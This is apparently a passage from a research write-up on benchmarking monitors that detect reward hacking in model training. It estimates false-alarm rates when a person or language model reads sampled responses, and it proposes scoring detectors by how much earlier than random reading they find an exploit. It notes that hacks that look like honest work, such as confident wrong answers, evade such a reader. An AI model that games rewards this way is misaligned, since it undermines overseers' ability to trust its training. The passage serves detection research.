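The reader, whether a person or another language model, would make mistakes. Five responses per step for 400 steps is 2,000 readings. If the reader wrongly calls one honest response in 1,000 a hack, 86% of clean runs will have at least one false alarm. A second reader who checks every flagged response would cut that to 0.2% if the two readers' errors were independent, though they probably wouldn't be. The baseline would also do worse on hacks that look like honest work, such as a confident wrong answer.

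Random reading can also serve as a baseline for scoring alarms that only direct attention. The benchmark could allow the same number of readings for each detector and use the detector to choose which steps, tasks or responses to read. The detector's score would be how many steps earlier this finds the first confirmed exploit than random reading does.
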